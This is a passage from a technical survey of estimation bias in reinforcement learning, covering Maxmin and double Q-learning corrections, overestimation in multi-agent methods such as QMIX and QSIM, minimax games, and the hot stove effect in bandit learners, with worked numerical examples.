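Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, turned the minimum into an adjustable correction. Their agent keeps N value estimates. For each action in the next state it takes the lowest of the N estimates, and it then uses the highest of these lows in the target:

target = r + γ · max over a′ of { min over i of Qᵢ(s′, a′) }

With N = 1 this is Q-learning. A larger N lowers the target, and at some point the average error changes from positive to negative.

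Lan and colleagues calculated where this happens when M actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent error spread evenly between −τ and τ. The average error in the target is γτ(1 − 2t), where

t = 1/(1 + 1/N) × 2/(2 + 1/N) × … × M/(M + 1/N)

For N = 1, this reduces to Thrun and Schwartz's formula from 1993. The table gives the error as a multiple of γτ.

| Actions | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 | N = 8 |
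|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.33 | −0.07 | −0.29 | −0.42 | −0.67 |
| 4 | +0.60 | +0.19 | −0.07 | −0.24 | −0.56 |
| 10 | +0.82 | +0.46 | +0.19 | 0.00 | −0.40 |

Two estimates are almost exactly the right number for two equally good actions, and four are right for ten. If the estimates share a fixed amount of data, each becomes noisier as N grows. This increases τ, which changes the size of the error but not its sign.

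Taking a minimum can also reduce the variance of the values. Lan and colleagues found that when N estimates divide the data among them, the minimum for an action varies less than a single estimate from all the data, provided N is at least 8. They point out that the right N can give both zero bias and lower variance. By their formula, though, N = 8 gives zero bias only if there are about 160 equally good actions. In a game with two actions, such as Chicken, N = 2 is nearly unbiased, but its variance is a third higher than that of a single estimate.

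They also tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard task in which every step gives a reward of −1 until a car reaches its goal, and added random noise to the reward. With little noise, Q-learning, double Q-learning, averaging and Maxmin performed about equally well. As the noise increased, the first three became much less stable than Maxmin. At the highest noise level, Q-learning and averaging failed to reach the goal within 5,000 steps.

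### Averages and mixtures

Averaging reduces the noise before the agent takes the maximum. Averaged-DQN, for example, computes its target from the average of the estimates made by several past versions of the network. If two actions are equally good and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, averaging four independent estimates reduces the bias from 0.56 to 0.28. Successive versions of one network are similar to each other, so the real reduction is smaller. Lan and colleagues point out that the remaining bias is still positive, because the agent takes the maximum over averages that are themselves noisy.

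In *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging*, Schmitt-Förster and Sutter (2024) therefore subtract a penalty from the average. When values are stored in a table, the penalty is the same for every action, so it lowers the target without changing which next action has the highest estimated value. The error can be positive or negative, depending on the size of the penalty and the number of tables. The method converges to the true values if the penalty shrinks to zero during training.

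Weighted double Q-learning mixes the single and double estimators, since their errors have opposite signs. In the worked example, giving the single estimator a weight of 0.55 makes the errors of +0.20 and −0.24 cancel. But the correct weight depends on the gap between the actions' true values, which the agent is still trying to estimate. The weight would be 0 if the two actions were equally good, and about 0.76 if their values differed by 2.

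Zhu and Rigotti (2021), in *Self-correcting Q-Learning*, found a way to do something similar without training a second estimate. Their agent compares its current estimates with those from the previous update, and selects the next action using

Q(now) − β · { Q(now) − Q(before) }

with β at least 1. It then values that action with the current estimates. An action whose estimate has just jumped upward, perhaps through luck, is therefore less likely to be selected. In a simplified setting, they proved that the error lies between those of the single and double estimators, and that some value of β removes it entirely. That value is unknown in practice, and they suggest trying 2, 3 or 4, or more if the rewards are very noisy.

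The best mixture can also differ between parts of the same task. Döring and colleagues describe a choice between two branches, each leading to several actions with random rewards. The left branch is better, but Q-learning can overrate the right branch if its rewards are much noisier. A method that underestimates can make errors elsewhere in the task.

Their method, ADDQ, learns the whole distribution of returns for each action instead of only the average. It shifts from the Q-learning update toward the double Q-learning update when an action's returns are widely spread compared with those of the other actions in that state. This spread measures reward variance rather than estimation uncertainty, but noisy rewards also make an average harder to estimate. Döring and colleagues say no rule predicts which existing methods will work well in a given environment.

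### When overestimation helps

In a small experiment, Lan and colleagues modified the textbook's left-or-right example to show that whether it is better to overestimate or underestimate action values depends on the task. Going right was still worth 0, but going left led to eight actions, each with a random reward within 1 of the same average. That average was +0.1 in one version, which made left the correct choice, and −0.1 in the other, which made right correct.

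When the noisy region was valuable, Q-learning found the best policy fastest. Maxmin with two to eight estimates also moved toward the best policy, but double Q-learning underestimated action values so much that it settled on a worse one. When the noisy region was not valuable, all the methods found the best policy. Double Q-learning was fastest, followed by Maxmin with many estimates.

The likely reason is that the bias affects exploration. Overestimation is largest where outcomes are noisiest, so it draws the agent toward noisy regions. This helps if those regions are good and wastes time if they are bad. Underestimation keeps the agent away from noisy regions, so the agent may never learn that one of them is good.

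Double Q-learning probably failed in the valuable case because all the estimates started near 0, below the true average of 0.1, and the learning rate was only 0.01. The action that looked best in one table could still have an entry near 0 in the other. Picking the wrong action does not explain the failure, since the eight actions were equally good. Starting values that are too low can therefore make a double estimator underestimate even when its theoretical bias is zero.

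### Settling on the wrong values

The errors described so far concern a single target, but an underestimate can also sustain itself over many updates. In *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*, Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021) asked where the values end up if the noise never disappears, as when a neural network always leaves some error. They looked for *fixed points*, sets of values that an update reproduces on average.

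In their example, an agent in state 0 can stay there and receive 1.1, or move to state 1 and receive 1. In state 1, it receives 1 at every step forever. With γ = 0.99, the true value of state 0 is 110 and that of state 1 is 100, so the agent should stay. Each estimate has an independent error spread evenly between −1 and 1.

If the agent already values state 0 at 110, staying looks better by 10, a gap far too large for the noise to reverse. But suppose it values state 0 at only 100.162. The target for staying is then 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.162 = 100.26, and the target for moving is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. The low value has reduced the gap to 0.26, so the noise lets staying look better only 62.2% of the time. The double estimator averages the two targets, weighted by how often each looks better, and returns 100.162 again, so the mistakes keep the value low.

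Another wrong fixed point is at 101.159, where the agent prefers to stay 92.9% of the time. The average update moves values below this point down toward 100.162 and values above it up toward 110. An agent that starts with equal values for both states is below 101.159.

Noise can by chance move the agent past the threshold, but this can take a very long time. When Ren and colleagues simulated a similar case 1,000 times, nearly a third of the runs had not found the correct solution after 200,000 updates. They also showed that the clipped minimum has several fixed points in a slightly modified example.

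Plain Q-learning has only one fixed point under this kind of noise, and repeated updates lead to it from any starting values. This is because changing each estimate by at most some amount changes the average maximum by at most that amount, and discounting then shrinks the change. But the resulting values can also be wrong. In this example, Q-learning would value state 1 at about 133, because that state has two equally good actions whose errors push up the maximum. State 0 would be valued only slightly higher, and staying would look better only about 60% of the time. Double Q-learning at least has a chance of reaching the correct solution here.

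To rule out the low fixed points, Ren and colleagues built a coarse model of the environment from the agent's past experience and used it to calculate a conservative estimate of each state's value. Their agent uses this estimate as the target whenever the usual target is lower. This substantially improved both double and clipped double Q-learning on a set of Atari games.

### Whether overestimation still limits deep reinforcement learning

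*Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) describes an agent that learns a distribution of returns and discards the largest values before computing its target. Performance fell substantially without this step, and the paper calls the step essential for stable learning.

Other researchers try to keep some of the overestimation. Omura, Ota and colleagues (2025) compared two critics in a small task in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator*. One used the best next action in its target, as Q-learning does, and the other averaged over the actor's own actions, much like SARSA. The first critic approached the best possible values faster because it did not have to wait for the actor to improve. When they added noise to the estimates, the first critic settled on values that were too high, while the second was barely affected.

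They therefore start training with a target close to the maximum and gradually shift to the average. Any early overestimation encourages the agent to try more actions, and the bias fades before training ends. In ten simulated movement tasks, adding this schedule raised the mean score from 493 to 740 for TD3 and from 658 to 746 for soft actor-critic, another widely used method. The gains cannot all be due to the treatment of bias, since the new target also speeds up learning in general. But the schedule also outperformed a target fixed at one point between the maximum and the average, which suggests that the best amount of overestimation changes during training.

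## Overestimation when several agents learn at once

Most of the corrections described so far were designed for a single agent in an environment that does not learn. Other learning agents can worsen overestimation by adding noise to an agent's payoffs, and a team that chooses its actions jointly can worsen it by taking the maximum over far more options. An opponent can instead cause underestimation, because a minimum over noisy estimates tends to be too low.

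### Noise from the other agents

The payoff table for Chicken is fixed, but a player's payoffs still vary because the other player's moves do. Suppose the other player prefers Dove and explores with ε = 0.1, so that it plays Hawk in 5% of rounds. Playing Hawk against it then usually yields 4 and occasionally 0, with a standard deviation of 0.87, compared with 0 if the other player never explored.

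In the mixed equilibrium, Hawk and Dove both have an expected payoff of 2, with standard deviations of 2 and 1 respectively. After an agent tries each action 25 times, the larger of its two average payoffs is expected to exceed 2 by about 0.18.

These figures apply to an *independent learner*, which runs ordinary Q-learning on its own actions and treats the other agents as part of the environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the simplest approach to learning with several agents.

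### Joint actions in a team

A team with a shared reward can instead learn the value of each *joint action*, a combination of one action per agent. Ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions, and the Q-learning target uses the highest of their estimated values.

*QSIM* applies its bound on the maximization bias to this case. For N agents with A actions each, and independent normal noise with standard deviation σ in every joint estimate, the bias is at most

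σ · √(2N ln A)

The bound on the bias grows with the square root of the number of agents. With five actions per agent, it is 1.79σ for one agent and 5.67σ for ten. If all joint actions are equally good, the bias itself is about 1.16σ for one agent and 5.3σ for ten.

The growth depends on the noise having no upper limit. *Regularized Softmax Deep Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Pan, Rashid and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which each estimate is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With five actions per agent, the highest estimate averages 0.83 for one agent, 0.96 for two and 0.99 for three. More agents add almost nothing, because no estimate can exceed 1.

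To reduce the bias, *QSIM* replaces the highest joint value with a weighted average. It starts from the joint action that looks best and considers every alternative in which a single agent changes its action. For ten agents with five actions each, this gives 50 candidates instead of nearly ten million joint actions. A candidate gets more weight if the changed action is likely to have effects similar to the original's. The average cannot exceed the highest estimate, but it could be too low.

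The main tests used combat scenarios from the video game StarCraft II, where each agent controls one unit and the game's built-in program controls the enemy. The table shows median win rates over five training runs for QMIX, a standard method for teams, with and without *QSIM*'s change.

| Scenario | QMIX | QMIX with *QSIM* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units against 64 weak ones | 84.0% | 86.3% |
| 8 marines against 9 | 69.4% | 96.6% |
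| 9 mixed units against 9 of the same types | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| 10 marines against 11 | 76.0% | 97.9% |

On MMM2, one of the hardest maps, the win rate rose from 38.3% to 75.6%. The value estimates were also closer to the returns the teams received. The team of nine, which had less room to improve, gained much less than the team of eight, so the gains do not simply increase with the number of agents. The advantage was also smaller in a version of the game with random unit types and starting positions.

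### How mixing values accumulates the error

QMIX gives each agent its own value estimates and uses a *mixing network* to combine them into a team value, rather than storing a separate value for every joint action. The network ensures that raising one agent's value never lowers the team value, so the team can find its best joint action by letting each agent pick its own best action.

When each agent takes the maximum over noisy value estimates, that maximum is too high on average, and the mixing network adds up the errors. *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) restates a proof that the resulting bias grows in proportion to the number of agents. For example, suppose the team value is a plain sum and each of ten agents has five equally good actions, with errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. Each maximum is then too high by 0.67ε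 on average, and the team value by 6.7ε.

This is consistent with *QSIM*'s square-root bound, which holds the noise in the team value fixed. When the team value is a sum of individual values with independent errors, that noise grows with the square root of N, so the bound becomes proportional to N. The true team value may also grow with N, in which case the relative error need not increase.

Yang and colleagues also showed that training the network can amplify the error. Suppose that all the values are correct, but the target is too high by Δ. Write w for an agent's weight, meaning how much the team value rises when that agent's value rises by 1. One training step with learning rate α raises each agent's value by 2αΔw, and these increases pass through the mixing network again. The team value therefore rises by about

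2α · Δ · (sum of the squared weights)

With three agents, α = 0.01 and Δ = 1, the rise is 0.06 if every weight is 1 and 0.54 if every weight is 3.

Pan and colleagues tested QMIX on a task where three slow predators must surround a faster prey. As QMIX's weights kept growing, its value estimates rose without limit and its performance collapsed, even though it already used Double DQN's correction. Taking the smaller of two estimates for each agent slowed the growth of the individual values, but the weights still increased. Penalizing large weights made the individual values grow instead. Their own method stabilized learning by penalizing team values that stray from the returns the team actually received and by replacing the maximum with a softer average.

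Yang and colleagues' method keeps several copies of each agent's network and of the mixing network. For each target, it takes the lowest value from a random subset of the copies, first for each agent's actions and then for the team. It also adds a penalty on the weights and offsets in the mixing network. Of six methods tested on three simulated tasks, including the predator task, it was the only one that learned stably in all of them. In a noisy StarCraft scenario with five marines against six, the minimums and the penalty together prevented severe overestimation, but neither did so alone.

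### An early measurement with separate critics

MADDPG, an actor-critic method, gives each agent its own critic, which sees the observations and actions of all the agents during training. *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics* (Ackermann et al., 2019) compared the critics' estimates with the returns from simulated runs of a cooperative navigation task.

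Ackermann and colleagues found that MADDPG tended to overestimate action values, especially early in training. This did not happen in every run, but the runs where it did ended with much worse performance. Using the smaller of two critics' values led to underestimation and higher actual returns. They also varied the number of agents and found no significant difference in relative overestimation. This is evidence that a larger group does not always have a larger bias, at least when each agent's policy chooses only its own action.

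All these measurements of value error come from cooperative tasks. The StarCraft enemies followed a fixed program, and the prey had finished its training before the predators began theirs. Ackermann and colleagues did test competitive tasks but compared only the rewards.

The growth of overestimation with the number of joint actions does not carry over directly to rivals, because a player in Chicken can't choose the other player's move. A player that took the maximum over all four combinations of moves would expect 4, the payoff from playing Hawk against Dove. That estimate would be too high even without noise, because the other player may not yield.

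### When the opponent minimizes

In a *zero-sum game*, whatever one player gains the other loses, so the opponent's best move is the one that minimizes the agent's payoff. Michael Littman's *minimax Q-learning* (1994) uses this fact. It learns a value for each pair of moves and builds its target from the next state's value, assuming both sides play well. *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning* (2019) extends the method to neural networks.

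Suppose each side has two actions, all four true payoffs are 0, and the agent's estimates of them are

| | Opponent's first action | Opponent's second action |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's first action | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Agent's second action | −0.6 | 1.0 |

If the agent must commit to one action and the opponent can respond, the first action guarantees −0.4 and the second −0.6. The higher guarantee, −0.4, is the *pure maximin value*. The agent can do better by randomizing between the two actions. If it plays the first with probability 57%, its expected payoff is 0.2 whatever the opponent does. This is the game's *mixed value*, the expected payoff when both sides choose their probabilities optimally.

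Suppose the four estimates have independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, and rank them from highest to lowest. A third of the time, the two highest belong to the same action of the agent, and the pure maximin value is the second highest estimate, which averages +0.30. In the other two thirds of cases, it is the third highest, which averages −0.30. The average error of the pure maximin value is therefore −0.10.

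The mixed value has no bias in this case. Swapping the two players reverses the sign of every payoff, and the noise is equally likely to favour either side, so each possible value is as likely as its negative and the average is zero. *The value of random zero-sum games* (Cosson and Massoulié, 2026) states this result for any game with random payoffs of this kind in which both players have the same number of actions. The value in a single game can still be wrong, and with ten actions a side its standard deviation is at least 0.1.

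An independent learner with the same data would not distinguish between the opponent's moves. It would have only two estimates, each based on twice as much data and with a standard deviation of 0.71. The larger one would be too high by 0.40 on average.

| How the agent values the next state | Average error | Ceiling with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest of its own two action values | +0.40 | +3.6 |
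| Pure maximin value | −0.10 | −0.9 |
| Mixed value | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows where the error would end up if every state were like this one and the noise never shrank. In this example, an agent that models its opponent as an optimizer loses most or all of the upward bias, while an agent that treats the opponent as part of the environment keeps it.

The direction of the error depends on the order of the two operations. Lee and Lee (2023), in *Suppressing Overestimation in Q-Learning through Adversarial Behaviors*, point out that values tend to be too low if the opponent responds to the agent's choice, and too high if the agent responds to the opponent's. In the example above, reversing the order changes the error from −0.10 to +0.10. Lee and Lee use an imaginary opponent to reduce overestimation in single-agent tasks. Maxmin Q-learning can be seen in the same way, with the opponent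 picking the least favourable of several estimates.

In *Search versus Knowledge*, Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko found a similar effect in the chess endgame of king and rook against king. They started from exact evaluations of every position, added symmetric noise, and had a program look ahead. The resulting evaluations were too favourable to White, who made the last choice in each line of play. Black's choice one move earlier did not cancel the bias, perhaps partly because a lone king has fewer moves to choose from. But the bias shifted most evaluations by a similar amount, so it did little to change which move looked best. Unless the noise was very large, White played better with deeper search, up to a point.

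### When the two sides are not equal

An agent with more actions than its opponent tends to overestimate the game's value. With three actions against two, and all true payoffs equal, the estimated mixed value is positive 69% of the time. Its average lies between the averages for the pure maximin value (0.13) and the value when the opponent commits first (0.43). An agent with two actions against three tends to underestimate the game's value. In large games, a small difference in the number of actions causes little bias. Cosson and Massoulié's result implies that with about 110 actions against 100, the bias is on the order of a hundredth of the noise in each payoff.

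Unequal true payoffs can also stop the upward and downward biases from cancelling. If one of the opponent's two actions is clearly better for it, the agent's estimate is effectively a maximum over two numbers, and the bias can reach +0.56. If one of the agent's own actions is clearly better, the estimate is effectively a minimum over two numbers, and the bias can fall to −0.56. Modelling the opponent therefore does not guarantee accurate values. Chicken is not a zero-sum game, so an agent that expected the other player to minimize the agent's payoff would be using the wrong model.

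### Two networks playing Pong

Measurements of overestimation in competitive play seem to be rare. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues trained two independent deep Q-networks against each other at the video game Pong, where scoring a point gave +1 and conceding one gave −1. Two equally skilled players should expect a return of about 0, but in most situations both networks predicted about 0.5. The players' actual returns always sum to zero, so the two predictions together were too high by about 1.

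Tampuu and colleagues attributed this to Q-learning's known bias and suggested, but did not test, double Q-learning as a remedy. But exploration could explain part of the gap. Each network made random moves at least 5% of the time during training. Q-learning estimates the score an agent would get if it stopped making random moves while its opponent continued to make them. Positive estimates from both networks could therefore have been accurate for good play against the opponent they trained with.

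Tampuu and colleagues also varied the reward for scoring from +1 down to −1, while the reward for conceding stayed at −1. At +1, the ball bounced off a paddle about 7 times per point. At −1, where both players are penalized whenever the ball goes out, it bounced about 650 times. Long rallies appeared only once the reward for scoring fell to −0.75. Tampuu and colleagues suggested that with more accurate values, the players might start to cooperate at a higher reward for scoring. That result would support the idea that biased values cause conflict, but they did not run the experiment.

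## Which actions end up overvalued

Overestimation can make an agent more aggressive only if the error favours some actions over others. Estimates are noisiest for actions that the agent has rarely tried or whose payoffs vary widely, so when the agent picks one of these actions, its estimate tends to be far too high. The agent then collects data that correct this error, but it may never retry an action that started badly, so the estimates of risky actions tend to be too low in the long run.

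### The case for rarely tried and risky actions

Suppose an agent knows that a safe action is worth 0. A risky action is truly worth −0.5, but the agent has tried it only once, and its payoffs have a standard deviation of 1. About 31% of the time, the risky action's estimate is above 0, so it looks better than the safe action. In those cases the estimate averages +0.64, which is 1.14 too high. The agent never overvalues the safe action because its payoff has no noise.

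The error shrinks as the agent tries the risky action more often.

| Tries of the risky action | How often it looks better | Its average estimate when it does | Bias in the larger of the two estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | +0.64 | +0.20 |
| 4 | 16% | +0.26 | +0.04 |
| 16 | 2% | +0.09 | +0.002 |

The standard deviation of an average payoff equals the standard deviation of a single payoff divided by the square root of the number of tries. An estimate can therefore be noisy because the payoffs vary widely or because the agent has tried the action only a few times. If an action's payoffs have a standard deviation of 4, its estimate needs 16 tries to become as precise as the estimate for the action above is after one.

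Noise matters even more when the actions are equally good. Suppose an agent has tried one action once and another 25 times, and each payoff has a standard deviation of 1. Each action looks better half the time. When the unfamiliar action looks better, its estimate is 0.78 too high on average, compared with 0.03 for the familiar action when that one looks better. With nine familiar actions instead of one, the unfamiliar action looks best about 38% of the time, rather than the 10% it would get from an even split.

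These calculations fix the number of tries in advance. A learner instead decides how often to try an action based on how earlier tries turned out, and this changes the direction of the error.

### The hot stove effect

A learner that repeats what went well and avoids what went badly corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the *hot stove effect*, because someone who burns a hand on a hot stove may avoid cold stoves too and never find out that most stoves are harmless. They showed that the effect biases learning against both risky and new options. The bias is weaker if the learner adapts slowly or imprecisely, but such a learner also sticks with bad options for longer.

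In the example above, suppose the agent tries the risky action once and then takes whichever action looks better. If the risky action looks better, the agent takes it again and receives −0.5 on average, which lowers the average estimate from +0.64 to +0.07. If the risky action looks worse, which happens 69% of the time, the agent takes the safe action and the estimate stays at −1.01 on average. Across both cases, the estimate now averages −0.68, which is 0.18 too low, although it was correct on average after the first try.

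Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that many common learners underestimate in this way. Their main condition is that, other things equal, a higher average payoff for an action never makes the agent less likely to choose it. With more than two actions, they also require that when the agent passes over an action, that action's payoffs don't affect which of the others it picks. Epsilon-greedy choice meets both conditions, as do some rules that add an *uncertainty bonus*, an extra amount for actions with little data. When the conditions hold, the average payoff of any given action after a fixed number of rounds is too low in expectation, unless its payoffs had no effect on how often the agent tried it.

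Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give an exact formula for this error:

bias = − covariance(average payoff, number of tries) / expected number of tries

The covariance is positive if the agent tries the action more often in runs where its payoffs are high, which makes the bias negative.

In a simulation with three options, Nie and colleagues found that a purely greedy learner kept underestimating even the best one. Such a learner can abandon the best option for good, but only after unlucky payoffs. Adding an uncertainty bonus soon eliminated the error for the best option, though the other two could remain underestimated.

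### Less data is enough

Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that a learner tends to underestimate an option if it tries the option less often after bad experiences. Earlier theories of this bias, called the hot stove effect, assumed that the learner stops trying the option. In Denrell's example, a learner observes two payoffs from an option with a true value of 0. If their average is positive, the learner collects ten more payoffs, and otherwise only one more. With a payoff standard deviation of 1, the final average is −0.141 in expectation, and it is negative about 59% of the time.

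The error comes from how much weight the first two payoffs keep in the final average. If they average +1, ten more payoffs dilute them to an expected final average of 2/12, or about +0.17. If they average −1, only one more payoff follows, so the expected final average is −2/3, or about −0.67.

For k initial payoffs, followed by h more after a good start or l more after a bad one, the expected error is

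−σ · √k · (h − l) / { √(2π) · (k + l) · (k + h) }

where σ is the standard deviation of a payoff. The error is proportional to σ, so a payoff standard deviation of 5 gives −0.705. This is the opposite of what the claim about high-variance actions predicts, because the action with the most variable payoffs is the one the learner underestimates most. The error would be positive if the learner collected more data after a bad start than after a good one.

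Denrell also proved that the bias occurs when the learner gives recent payoffs more weight, as an agent with a constant learning rate does. A Bayesian learner, which starts from a correct belief about how options vary and allows for the size of its sample, is right on average over many options, but most such learners still underestimate their option. In Denrell's simulations, half of the options were truly worth less than 0, yet 53.4% of learners believed that theirs was. The share rose to 57.7% with noisier payoffs. The average belief is still correct because learners with high beliefs have more data and so hold more extreme beliefs.

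### Why epsilon-greedy agents come to prefer safe actions

The hot stove effect can also determine which action an agent settles on. In *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, Haupt and Narayanan (2022) studied an epsilon-greedy agent that chooses between a safe action with a constant payoff and a risky action with the same average payoff. They proved that the probability of choosing the safe action approaches one as the number of rounds grows.

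The theorem assumes that the agent estimates each action's value as the plain average of its observed payoffs. The exploration rate ε must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that the rates add up to infinity, so that the agent never stops exploring. The safe action must always pay the same amount, and no other action may have a higher average payoff. The other actions' payoffs must follow continuous distributions that are symmetric around their averages, although the result also holds for an action that pays +1 or −1 with equal probability.

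The running total of the risky action's payoffs explains this result. If the safe payoff is 0, the risky action looks better while this total is above zero. The agent then takes it in almost every round, so the total keeps changing and may soon drop below zero. Once the total is below zero, the agent takes the risky action only when it explores, so the total rarely changes and can stay negative for a very long time. As ε shrinks, a negative total changes even less often, and the chance of finding the total above zero approaches 0.

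The same reasoning gives a rough figure for an agent whose ε stays at 0.1. The total changes in 95% of rounds when it is positive and in 5% when it is negative, so over a long run positive totals are typically larger than negative ones by a factor of √(95/5), or about 4.4. Because the total must average zero, positive totals must be rarer by the same factor. The risky action therefore looks better only about 19% of the time, and the agent takes it in about 22% of rounds instead of half. With ε = 0.01, the agent takes it in about 7%.

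The agent can favour the safe action even when its estimates are nearly correct. It keeps exploring, so its average for the risky action approaches the true value, but when the two actions are equally good, even a tiny underestimate decides the choice. If the risky action is better, the agent eventually prefers it, but this can take a long time, as Haupt and Narayanan found when they simulated a risky action whose average payoff was 0.1 higher than the safe one's. In other simulations, the agent favoured the safer action even when payoffs were asymmetric and, less completely, when both actions were noisy.

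Haupt and Narayanan (2026) call this behaviour risk aversion in *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand*, although the agent's objective does not penalize variance. If the agent estimated the two equal averages correctly, it would favour neither action. Haupt and Narayanan warn that a recommendation system that learns this way could neglect products just because the feedback on them is noisier.

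### Restoring neutrality

One remedy is to add an uncertainty bonus to each action's average payoff:

ρ · √(ln t / n)

Here t is the number of rounds so far, n is the number of times the agent has tried the action, and ρ sets the size of the bonus. If the agent neglects an action, t grows while n does not, so the bonus rises until the agent tries the action again, and an unlucky start no longer keeps the agent away. Haupt and Narayanan showed that if ρ is large enough, the agent chooses equally good actions equally often in the long run. In their simulations, the agent was close to neutral with ρ = 2 but not with ρ = 0.02.

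The other remedy divides each payoff by the square root of the probability with which the agent chose that action. Payoffs from rarely chosen actions then count for more, so the running total moves equally fast on average whether it is above or below zero. This makes the agent neutral between two equally good actions if it explores enough, but the remedy failed in a simulation with a third, worse action.

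Neither remedy makes the estimates unbiased. Dividing by the full probability instead of its square root would correct for the uneven sampling, but the simulated agent then favoured the risky action, probably because the total now moves faster below zero than above it and so spends more time above. Correcting the bias in an agent's estimates therefore does not guarantee that it will treat safe and risky actions alike.

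### Exceptions to the preference for safety

The preference for safe actions is not limited to epsilon-greedy agents. Denrell's *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) shows that even a learner that follows an optimal learning policy may come to prefer a sure payoff to an equally good uncertain one with symmetric outcomes.

But the preference can reverse if the risky action usually gives a reward slightly above its average and occasionally one far below it. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise, for an average of 0. After three tries, 73% of learners have seen only gains and value the action at 1. They keep choosing it until their first loss. In Denrell's model, too, learners can become risk-seeking when outcomes are skewed in this way.

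Learners in his model also take more risks if they can see what reward the action they did not take would have given. This information can correct an underestimate without the learner having to try the action again.

### Too high when chosen, too low on average

An agent can overestimate an action whenever it chooses it and still underestimate it in the long run. Suppose a purely greedy agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky one with symmetric payoffs that also average 0. After an initial try, it takes the risky action only while its estimate is above 0, and therefore too high. But the running total of the payoffs is certain to fall below 0 eventually, and the agent then drops the action for good, leaving its estimate below the true value. Half of such agents drop the risky action after one try, 82% within ten tries, and 94% within a hundred.

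Shin and colleagues explain the two errors with a general rule. Trying an action more often when it looks good lowers its expected average. Selecting an action because it looks good after the data are in, or stopping the experiment when it looks good, raises its expected average. For example, if an action gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and a learner tries it until the first success, the expected average is 0.69 instead of 0.5.

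When the effects occur together, the net error can be positive or negative. lil'UCB, a method for finding the best of several options, favours options that look good or have little data, stops once it has tried one option far more often than the rest combined, and reports that option. Shin and colleagues proved that the reported option's average payoff is always too high in expectation, even though the way lil'UCB collects data would by itself make it too low.

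The maximum in the Q-learning target also selects an estimate because it is high. In the example where the risky action is truly worth −0.5, its estimate is 0.18 too low on average after the second round. The larger of the two estimates is still 0.08 too high, and Q-learning would pass that one back to earlier states. But if the risky action were truly the better one and the agent had dropped it, the target would be too low and the agent would undervalue the whole state.

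### When an inflated value lasts

The agent can correct an inflated value only by trying the action again, which is impossible if it learns from a fixed set of recorded data. If the record contains a single lucky try of the risky action in the first example, the estimate remains 1.14 too high on average, however long the agent trains. Shin and colleagues similarly warn that when analysts use data collected by an adaptive algorithm, the option they select may earn less in practice than its recorded average.

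Even if the agent can try an overvalued action again, it may not get enough tries to correct the estimate. With plain averages, nine more tries reduce the effect of one lucky payoff to a tenth. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, it takes about 22 more tries to remove nine tenths of the error. In a large game, the agent may rarely encounter the same situation that many times.

Some choices allow no second try. If the agent in the first example has to commit permanently after one try, it picks the risky action 31% of the time and loses 0.5 on average when it does, an average loss of about 0.15 per decision. The hot stove effect does not reduce this loss, because it depends on what the agent does after the choice.

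Bootstrapping can also preserve the error. When an inflated value raises the estimate of an action that leads to it, correcting the later value lowers the earlier estimate only when the agent takes that action again and updates its entry. If states lead back to one another, their inflated entries can also keep each other high, as happened in the roulette experiment.

### When the error changes the agent's choice

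A lasting error changes behaviour only if it differs between actions, and Anschel and colleagues note that the bias from the maximum usually does. In a repeated game with a single state, however, bootstrapping gives no action a lasting advantage. The target for either action is its payoff plus γV, where V is the larger of the agent's two entries. If V is 5 too high and γ = 0.9, both targets are 4.5 too high, but they still differ only by the difference in payoffs. The entries can also differ because the agent has updated one more recently, leaving an older V in the other. Otherwise, a mistaken preference has to come from noise in the payoffs, and in that case the hot stove effect biases the agent against the more variable action. Roulette was an exception only because one of its actions, walking away, ended the game.

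When actions lead to different states, an action gains an advantage if the maximum in its next state is more biased. Suppose two actions give no immediate reward, and every option that follows has a true value of 0 and an estimate with a standard deviation of 1. If one action leads to a state with two options and the other to a state with four, the maximum is too high by an average of 0.56 in the first state and 1.03 in the second. With γ = 0.9, the estimated value of the action that leads to four options is therefore 0.42 higher on average. The advantage is about the same if both states have two options but the standard deviation is 0.2 in one state and 1 in the other. Lan and colleagues used this kind of difference in their left-or-right experiment.

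Long sequences add noise even where the agent has no choices to make. Anschel and colleagues considered a chain of states in which each value estimate adds its own independent error with standard deviation σ. The variance of the estimate for the first state is

σ² · (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …)

with one term for each state. For ten states and γ = 0.9, the standard deviation is 2.15σ. Now suppose an agent can either enter this chain or take an equally good action whose estimate has a standard deviation of σ. When the chain looks better, its estimate is about 1.55σ too high on average. When the other action looks better, its estimate is only about 0.34σ too high.

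In a repeated game where the state is the last pair of moves, every state offers the same actions, so if the maximum inflates some states' values more than others, the states must differ in noise or in how close their actions' values are. An action the agent seldom takes leads to states it seldom visits, where its estimates rest on little data. The maximum in those states is then likely to be more inflated, which raises the action's estimated value. But early bad payoffs from the action may also be keeping that estimate too low. The net error depends on how often the agent explores, how noisy the payoffs are and how much weight the agent gives to future payoffs.

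## Whether aggressive actions are the ones overvalued

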